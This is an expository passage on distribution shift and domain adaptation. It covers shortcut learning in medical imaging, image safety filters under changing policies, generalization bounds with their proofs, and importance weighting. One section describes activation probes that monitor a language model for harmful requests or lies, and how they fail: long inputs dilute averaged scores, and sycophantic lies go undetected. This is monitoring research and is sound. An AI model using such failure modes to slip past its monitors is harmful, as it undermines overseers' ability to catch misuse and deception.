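They also trained ten classifiers to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, varying only the seed. Two of these had nearly identical calibration on each of the four camera types in the training data, but clearly different calibration on a fifth type that was not in the training data. A clinic using the fifth type would get different risk estimates depending on which classifier the developer happened to keep.

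Underspecification also affects how much a classifier relies on a particular shortcut. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of a language model to identify the person a pronoun refers to. All were between 96.0% and 96.5% accurate, but the correlation between a version's gender associations for occupations and the actual share of women in those occupations ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

Simple models have the same problem. Many genetic variants occur together so regularly that developers keep only one from each cluster when they build a risk score. The researchers built 1,000 risk scores for eye pressure, each using a different selection of variants from these clusters. The scores performed about equally well on British test participants, but their performance varied much more on non-British participants. The rank correlation between performance on the two groups was only 0.135.

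### A pneumonia classifier that recognised the hospital

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), by Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, is an early study of a shortcut in medical imaging. They trained neural networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and held out X-rays from Indiana University's network as an external test set. Pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai data (34.2%) than in the NIH (1.2%) or Indiana (1.0%) data.

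The network trained on both hospitals had an AUROC of 0.931 on new X-rays from those hospitals and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. The 0.931 is misleading even for the original two hospitals, because the AUROC was 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within NIH, about the same as for networks trained on one hospital.

The combined figure is higher because, in nearly three quarters of the patient pairs that AUROC compares, the patient with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and the patient without it came from NIH. Anyone who knows which hospital each patient came from can order those pairs correctly without looking at the lungs. Zech and colleagues found that ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.861.

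The hospital is also easy to recognise from the image. A network trained to do so was correct for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH X-rays. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner to mark left and right. Removing the token wouldn't have hidden the hospital, because on average 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image were each sufficient to identify it with at least 95% certainty.

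To check whether the difference in pneumonia rates was responsible, the team built five training sets with 10,000 patients from each hospital. The overall rate was always 5%, but its division between the hospitals varied:

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUROC at the same two hospitals | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
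| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the rates are equal across hospitals, knowing the hospital doesn't help the network, and its results on the training hospitals and on new ones match. The more the rates differ, the better the network appears to perform on data from the hospitals it was trained on.

This is strong evidence that the shortcut inflates internal results. The evidence that it makes the network worse elsewhere is weaker, because the Indiana data contained only 39 cases of pneumonia and the confidence intervals in the last column overlap. The network trained on both hospitals' full data did better in Indiana (0.815) than the networks trained on NIH alone (0.725) or Mount Sinai alone (0.756), although these intervals overlap too. Pooling the hospitals may have helped, but much less than you would expect from the internal score.

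An external test can also miss a shortcut that exists in every hospital. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so a network can learn to detect the tube instead of the collapse. It might pass tests at many hospitals and still fail in an emergency department, where patients have not yet received a tube.

### Searching for shortcuts before training

Zech's team found the hospital shortcut because they suspected it. Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, propose a systematic search called G-AUDIT, which developers can run before they train a diagnostic classifier. It extends *Data AUDIT* (2023), an earlier method for medical images, to text and tables. For every recorded attribute, such as the patient's age or the year of the scan, it computes two quantities:

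- Utility is the amount of information the attribute gives about the label. It is the mutual information H(Y) − H(Y | A), where Y is the label, A is the attribute and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. G-AUDIT also corrects for associations that arise by chance.
- Detectability is how well a model can recover the attribute from the input itself. G-AUDIT trains a separate model to predict the attribute, then computes the mutual information between its predictions and the true values.

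An attribute is a likely shortcut only if it is both strongly related to the label and easy to detect in the input. A classifier gains nothing from detecting an attribute unrelated to the label, and it can't use one that leaves no trace in the input. When the label causes the input, as a disease causes changes in an X-ray, a model trained to predict the hospital might do so by detecting the disease. G-AUDIT therefore trains a separate model within each class, where all examples share the same label and the disease can't help predict the hospital.

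On 25,331 photographs of skin lesions, the year of collection and the original height and width of the image had the highest combined utility and detectability. Each had a utility of about 0.05 and a detectability of almost 0.9. The researchers had resized every image to the same dimensions, but traces of the original size remained. Image size has no medical meaning, but it can indicate which camera or clinic a picture came from. The patient's age had a utility of 0.035 but a detectability of only 0.11.

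A utility of 0.05 is hard to interpret, so Drenkow and colleagues estimated how much such an attribute could reduce a classifier's performance. They added an artificial mark to the images, adjusted how strongly it was associated with cancer, trained a classifier, and reversed the association in the test images. For a mark with the same utility as the year or image size, AUROC fell by about 0.2. This is close to a worst case, because the mark was perfectly detectable and a new domain will rarely reverse an association completely.

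G-AUDIT doesn't determine which attributes will fail in a new domain. Applied to the source data of the original two-feature example, it would give B a utility of 0.71 bits and A 0.28 bits. Those values are correct, but they don't show that B is the unreliable feature. In intensive-care records, G-AUDIT flagged ventilator use as highly detectable, and only someone with medical knowledge can judge whether that is a shortcut or a fair sign of severe illness. G-AUDIT also can't test attributes that nobody recorded. Zech's team noticed only after looking through images by hand that two departments at Mount Sinai used scanners from different manufacturers.

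### When the definition of the label changes

Removing shortcuts doesn't help if the correct answer is different in the new domain. Image safety filters face this problem, called concept shift, whenever a platform changes its content policy. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduces SafeEditBench, a benchmark built from about 60 unsafe images and copies edited to remove the offending detail. People labelled the same images under five policies, from the most permissive, L1, which allows everything, to the strictest, L5, which forbids even a kiss. The share of images labelled unsafe rises from 0% under L1 to 59% under L5.

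L1 and L5 disagree on 59% of the images. For any filter that looks only at the image, the error rates under these two policies must therefore add up to at least 59%, however good its training. (Theorists call the smallest achievable sum the joint error.)

The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a model that reads both images and text, under one policy at a time and tested it under all five. The scores are accuracy for L1, where no image is unsafe, and F1 for the others:

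| Fine-tuning | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 | L5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5 | 20.6 | 37.4 | 70.9 | 70.3 |
| On L1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| On L4 | 62.7 | 14.6 | 41.0 | 73.7 | 58.4 |
| On L5 | 40.7 | 19.2 | 41.0 | 73.0 | 84.4 |

The model fine-tuned on L1 scored perfectly under L1 by calling every image safe, since it had never seen an unsafe label. The model fine-tuned on L5 is a less extreme and more informative case. It gained 14 points under L5 and lost 7 under L1, where it wrongly rejected 59% of the images. Its scores under the other three policies hardly changed, so fine-tuning on a strict policy did less harm than the paper's description of severe drops suggests.

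The models also received the text of the policy with each image, so the task doesn't have to involve concept shift, because the same image and policy always have the same correct label. A model that read and applied the policy could do well under all five policies. The low scores show that fine-tuning under one policy doesn't teach a model to do this.

The same problem affects filters already released. QwenGuard-7B scored 84.6 on the benchmark that came with its training data, but 43.6 on another collection of unsafe images and 32.8 on SafeEditBench. Piao and colleagues trained a model on the same data with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for correct verdicts under the stated policy. Their version scored 71.8, 62.4 and 45.6 on the same three benchmarks. Without any fine-tuning, the model scored slightly higher on SafeEditBench, at 48.7.

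### Classifiers that read a language model's activations

A probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's activations as input. Activations are the lists of numbers that the model computes internally for each token (a word or part of a word). Because the model computes them anyway, using a probe takes much less compute than asking a second language model to read the text. But probes can fail under all the kinds of shift described so far.

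Longer inputs can be enough to make a classifier fail. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to flag requests for help with cyberattacks in the input to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The training inputs were short, while the long test inputs had up to a million tokens, mostly code. This is close to pure covariate shift, because a harmful request is still harmful when the text around it is longer.

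The simplest probe averages the scores it gives each token. It missed 13.7% of harmful requests in short inputs and 99.1% in long ones, because a short passage barely changes an average over hundreds of thousands of tokens. An attention probe, which learns to give some tokens more weight, missed 10.0% and 87.9%. These figures depend on thresholds that the team had set using short inputs. Some of the misses may therefore occur because all long inputs score lower, and the probes may rank harmful long inputs above harmless ones more reliably than the figures suggest.

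Training on long inputs reduced the attention probe's misses to 1.3% but made training 22 times more expensive. A different probe design did almost as well without any long training inputs. It computes a weighted average over every stretch of ten tokens and uses the highest result, so total length matters much less. This probe missed 3.0% of harmful requests in long inputs and wrongly flagged 1.2% of ordinary ones. Using the single highest token score is riskier, since a million harmless tokens will probably include a few with high scores. One such probe missed nothing but flagged 82% of ordinary long inputs.

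A change of task is harder to correct. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, trained more than 2,000 probes to predict whether a language model's answer was correct. They measured how well each probe ranked answers by reliability, on a scale where 1 is a perfect order and 0 is random. These are the results for one of the best designs, a small neural network that reads the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B:

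| Training data for the probe | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the test | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Many other datasets, from the same and different tasks | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| No probe: the probability the model gave its own answer | 0.57 | −0.01 |

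For short answers on a new task, a developer would have done better using the model's own probability, which needs no training, than using the probe.

Design choices that hardly affected scores on source data mattered much more under shift, so a developer who tested only on source data would have had little reason to prefer the better design. Probes on the middle layer scored 0.58 on their own dataset, against 0.52 for probes on the last layer, but on a different task the scores were 0.25 and −0.05. Averaging over all the answer's tokens scored about the same on source data as using only the last token (0.58 against 0.57), but on a different task it scored 0.25 against 0.09.

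The activations still contain information about correctness in the new domain. When Stacey and colleagues trained a new probe on each dataset, it worked on that dataset. They conclude that the relationship between the activations and correctness changes from one dataset to another. The size of the effect is uncertain, because a new task also brings different topics, lengths and difficulty. It also depends on how the answers are graded. When a language model graded them, a probe trained on one dataset from a different task kept 66% of its score on short answers, compared with 51% under the automatic measure used in the table.

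If the relationship changes, there may be no single probe that works on all the datasets, as with the safety policies. Or such a probe may exist, but one dataset doesn't contain enough information to find it, as in the tied version of the two-feature example.

The second explanation has good support for probes that detect false statements. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B for five kinds of truth, such as facts about the world, logic and fiction. Each probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own kind and transferred well to the other four. But the probes' AUROC was about 0.55, close to chance, on sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its own answer to agree with a user who claims expertise.

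The probes also failed when the prompt asked the model to play a dishonest person, so that a true statement counted as the lie. A probe trained on these reversed cases had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary statements, well below chance.

A single linear probe trained on all the domains together nevertheless did about as well in each domain as the best probe trained on a single domain. So one direction in the activations works in all of these domains, but training on one domain fails to find it. The joint probe was trained on examples from every test domain, so it is unclear whether it would detect a new kind of lie. Methods that train for invariance compare several domains to try to find features that work across them.

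The comparison of two probes can be made more exact. A linear probe is a list of weights w, and the usual measure of similarity between two such lists is the cosine of the angle between them. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, use a different measure,

$$\frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}},$$

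where Σ is the covariance matrix of the target activations, which describes how much they vary in each direction. This is the correlation between the scores that the two probes give to target inputs. It can be very different from the ordinary cosine. Suppose there are two uncorrelated dimensions with variances 100 and 0.01, and two probes with weights (1, 10) and (1, −10). The cosine is −0.98, which suggests that the probes are near opposites. But the data hardly vary in the second dimension, so the probes give almost the same scores, and the correlation is +0.98.

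A source probe's similarity to a probe trained on the target domain can predict how well the source probe will do there. In tests across three language models and 24 datasets, a linear fit on this similarity explained at least 93% of the variation in target AUROC under every condition tested. A linear fit on the ordinary cosine explained as little as 6%.

They also derived why the relationship is nearly straight. Let s be the gap between the average scores of the two classes, divided by the spread of scores within a class. If the classes are equally common and the scores within each class follow a normal distribution, then

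$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{\sqrt{2}}\right), \qquad \text{similarity} \approx \frac{s}{\sqrt{4+s^2}}.$$

Both curves flatten as s grows, and the two effects nearly cancel. From s = 1 to s = 2, the similarity rises from 0.45 to 0.71 and the AUROC rises from 0.76 to 0.92.

The second formula requires the target probe to separate the classes very widely, as it did in every dataset tested. In simulations, the share of variation explained fell to 67% when the separation was small and to 84% when one class was much rarer than the other. The target probe also has to be close to the best linear one, as logistic regression usually is. With a simpler probe that subtracts one class average from the other, the share was 79%. Using the covariance within each class instead of the total covariance also lowered the share, to 83%.

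The method's main practical limitation is that training the target probe requires labelled target data, and a developer who has that data can measure the source probe's AUROC on it directly. The result is therefore more useful for explaining why a probe failed than for predicting failure.

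## What a measured distance between domains says about error

A developer without target labels can measure how much the target inputs differ from the source inputs, but not the target error. Ben-David and colleagues proved an inequality that connects the two.

### The bound

Let H be the set of classifiers that the developer is choosing from, such as all linear classifiers on a fixed list of word counts. For every classifier h in H,

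$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{H\Delta H}(D_S, D_T) + \lambda.$$

The first term on the right is the source error, which the developer can estimate from labelled source data.

The second term is half the HΔH-divergence, a distance between the two input distributions. Any two classifiers in H disagree on some set of inputs, and HΔH is the collection of all these disagreement sets. The distance is twice the largest gap between the probabilities that the two domains give to one of them:

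$$d_{H\Delta H}(D_S, D_T) = 2 \sup_{h,h' \in H} \big|\Pr\nolimits_{S}[h(x) \neq h'(x)] - \Pr\nolimits_{T}[h(x) \neq h'(x)]\big|.$$

The distance runs from 0 to 2. Suppose every filter in H blocks messages with more than a certain number of links. Two such filters disagree on the messages whose link count lies between their cut-offs. If messages with three to eight links make up 10% of the current users' mail and 35% of the new user's, and no other range differs by more, the distance is 2 × (0.35 − 0.10) = 0.5.

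The third term, λ, is the lowest total error that a single classifier in H can achieve on the two domains:

$$\lambda = \min_{h \in H}\,[\varepsilon_S(h) + \varepsilon_T(h)].$$

The classifier that achieves this minimum, h\*, is usually not the one the developer has trained, and the bound holds even if h\* is unknown. If no classifier in H works in both domains, λ is large. For example, λ is at least 59% for the image safety policies L1 and L5 when the filter sees only the image.

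### Why the distance depends on the classifiers

A more obvious choice is the total variation distance, which uses the largest gap in probability over all sets of inputs. Ben-David and colleagues also prove a bound with this distance, but give two reasons for replacing it.

One problem with total variation is that nobody can estimate it reliably from samples. Suppose two batches of photographs come from the same camera. The set of exactly the photographs in the second batch contains all of that batch and none of the first, so the measured total variation is as large as possible even though the domains are identical. A class of classifiers with limited complexity can't pick out arbitrary sets of photographs, so samples of reasonable size are enough to estimate the probabilities of the sets where two of its classifiers disagree.

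Total variation also counts differences that can't affect the error of any filter in H. If one user gets mail at night and another during the day, the two mailboxes are far apart in total variation. But if no filter in H uses the time of arrival, the HΔH-divergence can still be zero.

### The proof

The proof needs one fact about disagreement. If h gives the wrong answer on an input, then either h disagrees with h\* there or h\* is wrong too. The error of h is therefore at most the error of h\* plus the probability that the two disagree. This is the triangle inequality for classification error. Writing ε(h, h\*) for the probability of disagreement, the argument is:

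$$
\begin{aligned}
\varepsilon_T(h) &\le \varepsilon_T(h^*) + \varepsilon_T(h,h^*) \\
&\le \varepsilon_T(h^*) + \varepsilon_S(h,h^*) + |\varepsilon_T(h,h^*) - \varepsilon_S(h,h^*)| \\
&\le \varepsilon_T(h^*) + \varepsilon_S(h,h^*) + \tfrac12 d_{H\Delta H} \\
&\le \varepsilon_T(h^*) + \varepsilon_S(h) + \varepsilon_S(h^*) + \tfrac12 d_{H\Delta H} \\
&= \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac12 d_{H\Delta H} + \lambda.
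\end{aligned}
$$

The first line applies the triangle inequality in the target domain. The second replaces disagreement on the target with disagreement on the source, plus the difference between the two. The third uses the definition of the distance. Because h and h\* are both in H, the probability that they disagree differs between the domains by at most half the distance. The fourth applies the triangle inequality again in the source domain, where h and h\* can disagree only if at least one of them is wrong. The last line collects the two errors of h\* into λ.

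Suppose h has a source error of 4%, h\* has an error of 1% in each domain, and the distance is 0.4. Then h and h\* disagree on at most 4% + 1% = 5% of source inputs. They disagree on at most 5% + 20% = 25% of target inputs, where the 20% is half the distance. Since h\* is wrong on 1% of target inputs, h is wrong on at most 26% of them.

### Estimating the distance with a domain discriminator

The distance does not depend on class labels, so a developer can estimate it from unlabelled data. The developer mixes source and target inputs, labels each one with the domain it came from, and trains a classifier, called a domain discriminator, to tell the domains apart.

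To see why it works, let G be the set of inputs that the discriminator assigns to the target. Its error on source inputs, e_S, is the source probability of G. Its error on target inputs, e_T, is one minus the target probability of G. The gap between the two probabilities of G is therefore 1 − e_S − e_T, and the best discriminator whose set G belongs to HΔH gives

$$d_{H\Delta H} = 2\,(1 - e_S - e_T).$$

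A discriminator that can do no better than guessing gives a distance of 0, and a perfect one gives 2. With a source error of 4% and λ of 2%, and ignoring sampling error, the bound is:

| Best discriminator's error on each domain | Distance | Bound on target error |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 6% |
| 40% | 0.4 | 26% |
| 25% | 1.0 | 56% |
| 5% | 1.8 | 96% |

In the last row, the bound excludes almost no error rates. The bound is below 50%, the error of a coin flip, only if the best discriminator is wrong on more than 28% of each domain. Real domains are often much easier to tell apart. The network that Zech's team trained to recognise the hospital identified it correctly for more than 99.9% of X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH. If H contains networks like this one and the classifier that always answers "no", the distance between the two hospitals is almost 2.

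The distance depends on the best discriminator in HΔH, which is a richer class than H. Training rarely finds the best one, and Ben-David and colleagues note that for linear classifiers the search is computationally intractable in general. A trained discriminator therefore gives only a lower limit on the distance, so it can prove that the distance is large but not that it is small. Suppose training found the discriminator with 40% errors, but the best one in HΔH has 30%. The distance is then 0.8, and the correct bound is 46% instead of 26%.

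Sampling error adds another term. If the developer measures the distance on m unlabelled inputs from each domain, the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ after adding

$$4\sqrt{\frac{2v\ln(2m) + \ln(2/\delta)}{m}},$$

where v is the VC dimension of H, the largest number of inputs that classifiers in H can label in every possible way. Ben-David and colleagues tested their theory on Amazon product reviews, using linear classifiers with a VC dimension of 1,601 and between 5,000 and 6,000 unlabelled reviews per product type. For those values the extra term is about 9, although an error rate can't exceed 1. Reducing it to five percentage points would take roughly 420 million reviews from each domain. They say plainly that their data were far too few for a meaningful numerical bound, and they left the term out.

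### How well the distance tracks error in practice

The approximate distance was still informative in a task of classifying reviews as positive or negative, with clothing as the target domain and other products as sources. More distant sources led to higher target error, as the theory suggests. But for books and DVDs, the distance term alone was well above one half, so the bound on target error would have been higher than the error rate of random guessing for any classifier.

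The distance also helps determine how useful source data are once some target labels are available. Ben-David and colleagues analyse a classifier that minimises a weighted average of its source and target errors. In a simplified version of their bound, with the same 1,601-dimensional class and a total gap of 0.715 between the domains, source data stop being useful at about 3,130 labelled target examples. Beyond that point, even unlimited source labels don't improve the bound, because they can't remove the bias.

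A small distance is no use if the features that produce it have lost the information needed for the task. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, which contains the first version of the bound, tested this on a program that labels words as nouns, verbs and so on. The source was the *Wall Street Journal* and the target was biomedical abstracts. They compared three ways of representing each word and its context:

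| Representation | Approximate distance | Training loss on source | Target error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 3 million original features | 1.796 | 0.003 | 25.3% |
| 200 random combinations of them | 0.223 | 0.254 | 56.1% |
| 200 combinations chosen using words common to both domains | 0.211 | 0.070 | 21.6% |

The random combinations cut the distance by almost 90% and more than doubled the error. They made it hard to distinguish not only the two kinds of text but also nouns from verbs. The third representation had nearly the same distance as the random combinations but the lowest target error, because it kept much more of the useful information. This result encouraged researchers to minimise the distance and the source error together during training.

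For modern neural networks, the computed bound on error is usually too loose to be useful. Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, evaluated existing bounds on image classification and found that all of them were vacuous, meaning that they excluded no error rate of practical interest. Much of the looseness came from the sampling terms. They obtained far better guarantees by replacing the worst-case sampling analysis with one that depends on the data.

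More data wouldn't solve the whole problem, because even the exact distance can overstate how much the error of h changes between domains. The third line of the proof uses the pair of classifiers whose disagreement changes most between the domains, while the error of h depends only on h and h\*. *Lecture 2* of Feng and Tian's (2024) short course on transfer learning gives an example due to Hanneke and Kpotufe. Inputs are numbers, and each classifier labels inputs below some cut-off as positive. The source inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 2, and the target inputs between 0 and 1. The correct cut-off is 0.5 in both domains, so λ is zero.

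The interval from 0 to 1 contains half of the source inputs and all of the target inputs. The distance is therefore 1, and the bound adds 50 points to the source error. But a classifier's mistakes all lie between its own cut-off and 0.5, where target inputs are at most twice as common as source inputs. A classifier with a source error of 2% therefore has a target error of at most 4%, whereas the bound is 52%.

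The distance is symmetric, so swapping the two domains leaves it at 1, but the swap can greatly increase the target error. Suppose the source inputs run from 0 to 1, the target inputs run from 0 to 2, and the correct label is always positive. A classifier with its cut-off at 1 makes no source errors but is wrong on half the target. The bound is also 50%, so it is exact here. Any valid bound that uses only the source error, this distance and λ must be at least 50% in this case, so it must be too high for the case before the swap. A large distance is therefore a reason to test a classifier in the new domain, but it is poor evidence that the classifier will fail there.

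### Discrepancy distance

The HΔH-divergence counts disagreements, which suits classifiers that are simply right or wrong. If a model predicts a number, such as a patient's blood pressure, the size of the disagreement matters too. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, therefore replaced the probability of disagreement with an average loss L:

$$\text{disc}_L(D_S, D_T) = \max_{h,h' \in H} \big|\mathbb{E}_{S}[L(h(x),h'(x))] - \mathbb{E}_{T}[L(h(x),h'(x))]\big|.$$

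This is called the discrepancy distance. When L is 1 for a disagreement and 0 otherwise, the distance equals half the HΔH-divergence. When L is the absolute difference, the distance measures how much the average gap between two models' predictions can change from one domain to the other. Like the HΔH-divergence, it can be estimated from unlabeled samples when H isn't too complex.

The choice of H and L determines which differences between the domains affect the discrepancy. For linear models with squared loss, the discrepancy depends only on the averages of squares and products of the features. If the only feature is always +1 or −1 in the source and follows a standard normal distribution in the target, its average square is 1 in both, so the discrepancy is zero even though the distributions are very different. This can't happen with a flexible enough class. Mohri's lecture slides *Domain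 Adaptation* give the result for models built from Gaussian kernels, which can approximate any continuous function. Under squared loss, the discrepancy for these models is zero only if the two input distributions are the same.

Mansour and colleagues also derived a different bound on the target error, for losses that satisfy the triangle inequality. Let h\*_S and h\*_T be the best classifiers in H for the source and for the target. For classification, the bound is

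$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_T(h^*_T) + \varepsilon_S(h, h^*_S) + \text{disc}(D_S,D_T) + \varepsilon_S(h^*_S, h^*_T).$$

The newer bound avoids counting the same unavoidable error several times. Suppose the two domains are identical and H contains just one classifier, with 20% error. The newer bound gives the correct 20%, while the bound of Ben-David and colleagues gives 60%, from 20% for the source error plus 40% for λ. But the newer bound can be worse if the best source classifier and the best target classifier disagree on many source inputs, even though some third classifier does well in both domains. It also includes the target error of h\*_T, so evaluating it still requires target labels.

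Other researchers have tried to tighten the discrepancy by comparing a smaller, local set of classifiers. *Best-Effort Adaptation* (2023) points out that these local versions can't be estimated in the standard setting, where the target data have no labels, so an adaptation method can't use them there.

### The term that needs target labels

Two problems can have the same source data, the same unlabelled target data and the same distance, but very different target errors. In the two-feature example from the previous section, the source classifier follows feature B, and the features agree on 77% of source inputs but 38% of target inputs. For classifiers that use both features, the distance is 2 × (0.77 − 0.38) = 0.78.

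If B has become unreliable and matches the label only 30% of the time, the best single classifier for both domains follows A, with 20% error in each, so λ is 40%. If A is the one that has changed, the best classifier follows B, with 5% error in each, and λ is 10%. The two cases compare as follows:

| What changed in the target | Source error | Half the distance | λ | Bound | Actual target error |
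|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B became unreliable | 5% | 39% | 40% | 84% | 70% |
| A became unreliable | 5% | 39% | 10% | 54% | 5% |

The two bounds differ only in λ, and the unlabelled data contain no information about it. Estimating λ requires labelled target data. Ben-David and colleagues remark that a developer with enough of that data to estimate λ accurately would not need to adapt a source classifier.

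The usual solution is to assume that λ is small. This is reasonable for product reviews, because a classifier that gives positive weight to words like "excellent" and negative weight to words like "waste" should work for both books and kitchenware. The assumption is harder to defend in general. *Euclid's Gift* (2025), which trains models on geometry problems to improve their spatial reasoning, uses the bound to justify this approach. It treats λ as effectively zero, on the grounds that larger and better-trained models will eventually do both tasks almost perfectly.

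The trouble with this argument is that adding classifiers to H, which can only lower λ because there are more candidates for h\*, can also raise the distance and never lowers it, because there are more pairs whose disagreement might change between the domains. A class flexible enough to make λ negligible may also be flexible enough to tell the domains apart perfectly, and then the large distance makes the bound useless. Making the inputs look alike can't offset a large λ either. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, stresses that matching the input distributions can't supply missing information about the labels.

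### Similar inputs with different labels

A small distance and a small λ are enough together. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved that, in general, no method that uses labelled source data and unlabelled target data can do without either one. This holds even under covariate shift, the assumption that each input keeps its label probabilities across domains.

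The construction for a small distance without a small λ uses 2,000 points in a row. The source domain consists of the odd-numbered points, all equally likely and all negative. The target domain consists of the even-numbered points. Each classifier in H labels everything before some cut-off positive and everything after it negative, so any two classifiers disagree on a stretch of consecutive points. In every stretch, the numbers of odd and even points differ by at most one. The distance is therefore 2 × 1/1,000 = 0.002, and by this measure the domains are nearly identical.

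Now suppose that the target points are either all negative or all positive. Covariate shift holds in both cases, because the domains share no points, so none can have conflicting labels. The learner also receives the same data in both cases. Whatever classifier it returns, its target errors in the two cases add up to 100%, so at least one of them is 50% or more. So in at least one of the cases, the learner has at least a one-half probability of returning a classifier with 50% error or more. More data can't change this, because neither sample shows which case is real. If the target points are positive, λ is 100%, because moving the cut-off to get more target points right gets at least as many source points wrong. The bound therefore allows for the failure, but the learner can't tell from its data whether λ is this large.

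The second construction has a small λ and a large distance. Source inputs lie on a line from 0 to 100. They are positive up to 97, negative from 97 to 99, and positive again from 99 to 100. All target inputs lie in the last stretch, between 99 and 100, where source and target points alternate as before so that none coincide. Again, the target points are either all positive or all negative:

- If they are positive, the classifier that calls everything positive has 2% source error and no target error, so λ is 2%.
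- If they are negative, a cut-off at 97 gives 1% source error and no target error, so λ is 1%.

In each case, some classifier is good for both domains, but the learner can't tell which one. Minimising the source error leads to the cut-off at 97, which is wrong on every target input in the first case and right on every one in the second. Giving extra weight to the source points nearest the target reverses both results.

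Alternating points with opposite labels are artificial. In most real tasks, an input's close neighbours tend to share its label, and Ben-David and colleagues wrote in their earlier paper that they believed cases like this don't arise in realistic problems if H is rich enough. But the example shows a real weakness in the covariate shift assumption, which constrains labels only for inputs that can occur in both domains. Two hospitals will practically never produce the same X-ray, pixel for pixel, so almost any labelling of the target sample is compatible with covariate shift. Methods that rely on covariate shift also need some assumption about how labels carry over from one input to similar ones.

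Even under strong assumptions of this kind, a learner may need many examples. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, studied cases in which the two domains are closely related and a classifier from a small, known class makes no errors on the target. Even in these cases, the number of examples needed grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. They also found settings where most of those examples can be unlabelled target inputs, and the learner needs no more labelled source data than in an ordinary learning problem. In those settings, unlabelled target data provably help the learner choose a better classifier, besides helping the developer measure the distance between the domains.

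## Reweighting the source data to match the target

Under covariate shift, labelled source data show how often a classifier is wrong on each kind of input, and unlabelled target data show how common that kind of input is in the target domain. Importance weighting combines the two. It gives every source example a weight, which is the density of its input in the target domain divided by the density in the source domain:

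$$w(x) = \frac{p_T(x)}{p_S(x)}.$$

### Why the weights recover the target error

Let e(x) be the probability that the classifier is wrong on input x. Under covariate shift, e(x) is the same in both domains, so

$$\varepsilon_T = \sum_x p_T(x)\,e(x) = \sum_x p_S(x)\,\frac{p_T(x)}{p_S(x)}\,e(x) = \mathbb{E}_S[w(x)\,e(x)].$$

The last expression is an average over source data, so the developer can estimate it without target labels. The middle step divides by p_S(x), so every input that can occur in the target must also be possible in the source.

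Suppose group A makes up 90% of the source and group B 10%, while each makes up half of the target. The classifier has 5% error on group A and 30% on group B. For 1,000 source examples:

| Group | Examples | Errors | Weight | Weighted errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 45 | 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 | 25 |
| B | 100 | 30 | 0.5/0.1 = 5 | 150 |
| Total | 1,000 | 75 (7.5%) | | 175 (17.5%) |

The source error is 7.5%, and the weighted figure of 17.5% is the target error.

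The developer can also use the same weights in training, by minimising a weighted average of the losses. Suppose another classifier has 12% error on group A and 15% on group B. Its plain source average is 12.3%, worse than the original classifier's 7.5%. But its weighted average is 13.5%, compared with 17.5% for the original, so it is the right choice for the target.

The weights matter here because neither classifier is better on both groups. Shimodaira (2000) showed in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* that the density ratio is the best weight in large samples when the model is too simple to represent the true relationship. If the model can represent it, equal weights are best, because the same fit is correct for both source and target, and unequal weights only add noise. In moderate samples, the best weights lie between these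 two.

### What the weights cost

In the example, 100 people from group B supply 150 of the 175 weighted errors, so the estimate depends mostly on a tenth of the data. A common measure of this loss is the effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{(\sum_i w_i)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{1{,}000^2}{900 \times 0.56^2 + 100 \times 5^2} \approx 360.$$

By this measure, the 1,000 source examples carry about as much information as 360 labelled target examples. That figure is too high here because the formula assumes that errors are unrelated to weights, and the heavily weighted group has the most errors. The weighted estimate has a standard error of 2.7 percentage points, and about 200 labelled target examples would give the same precision.

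Raising each weight to a power λ between 0 and 1 reduces the variance but brings back some of the bias. With λ = 0.5, the effective sample size in the example rises to 800, but the weighted error (after dividing by the total weight) is 11.3% instead of 17.5%. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) argues that choosing a single exponent ignores uncertainty about how much correction is best, and proposes averaging models instead.

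### Estimating the ratio

Developers rarely know either density. They could estimate both and divide, but *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection* reports that this tends to perform poorly because density estimation is hard. Estimating the ratio directly is easier, and the domain discriminator from the previous section can do it.

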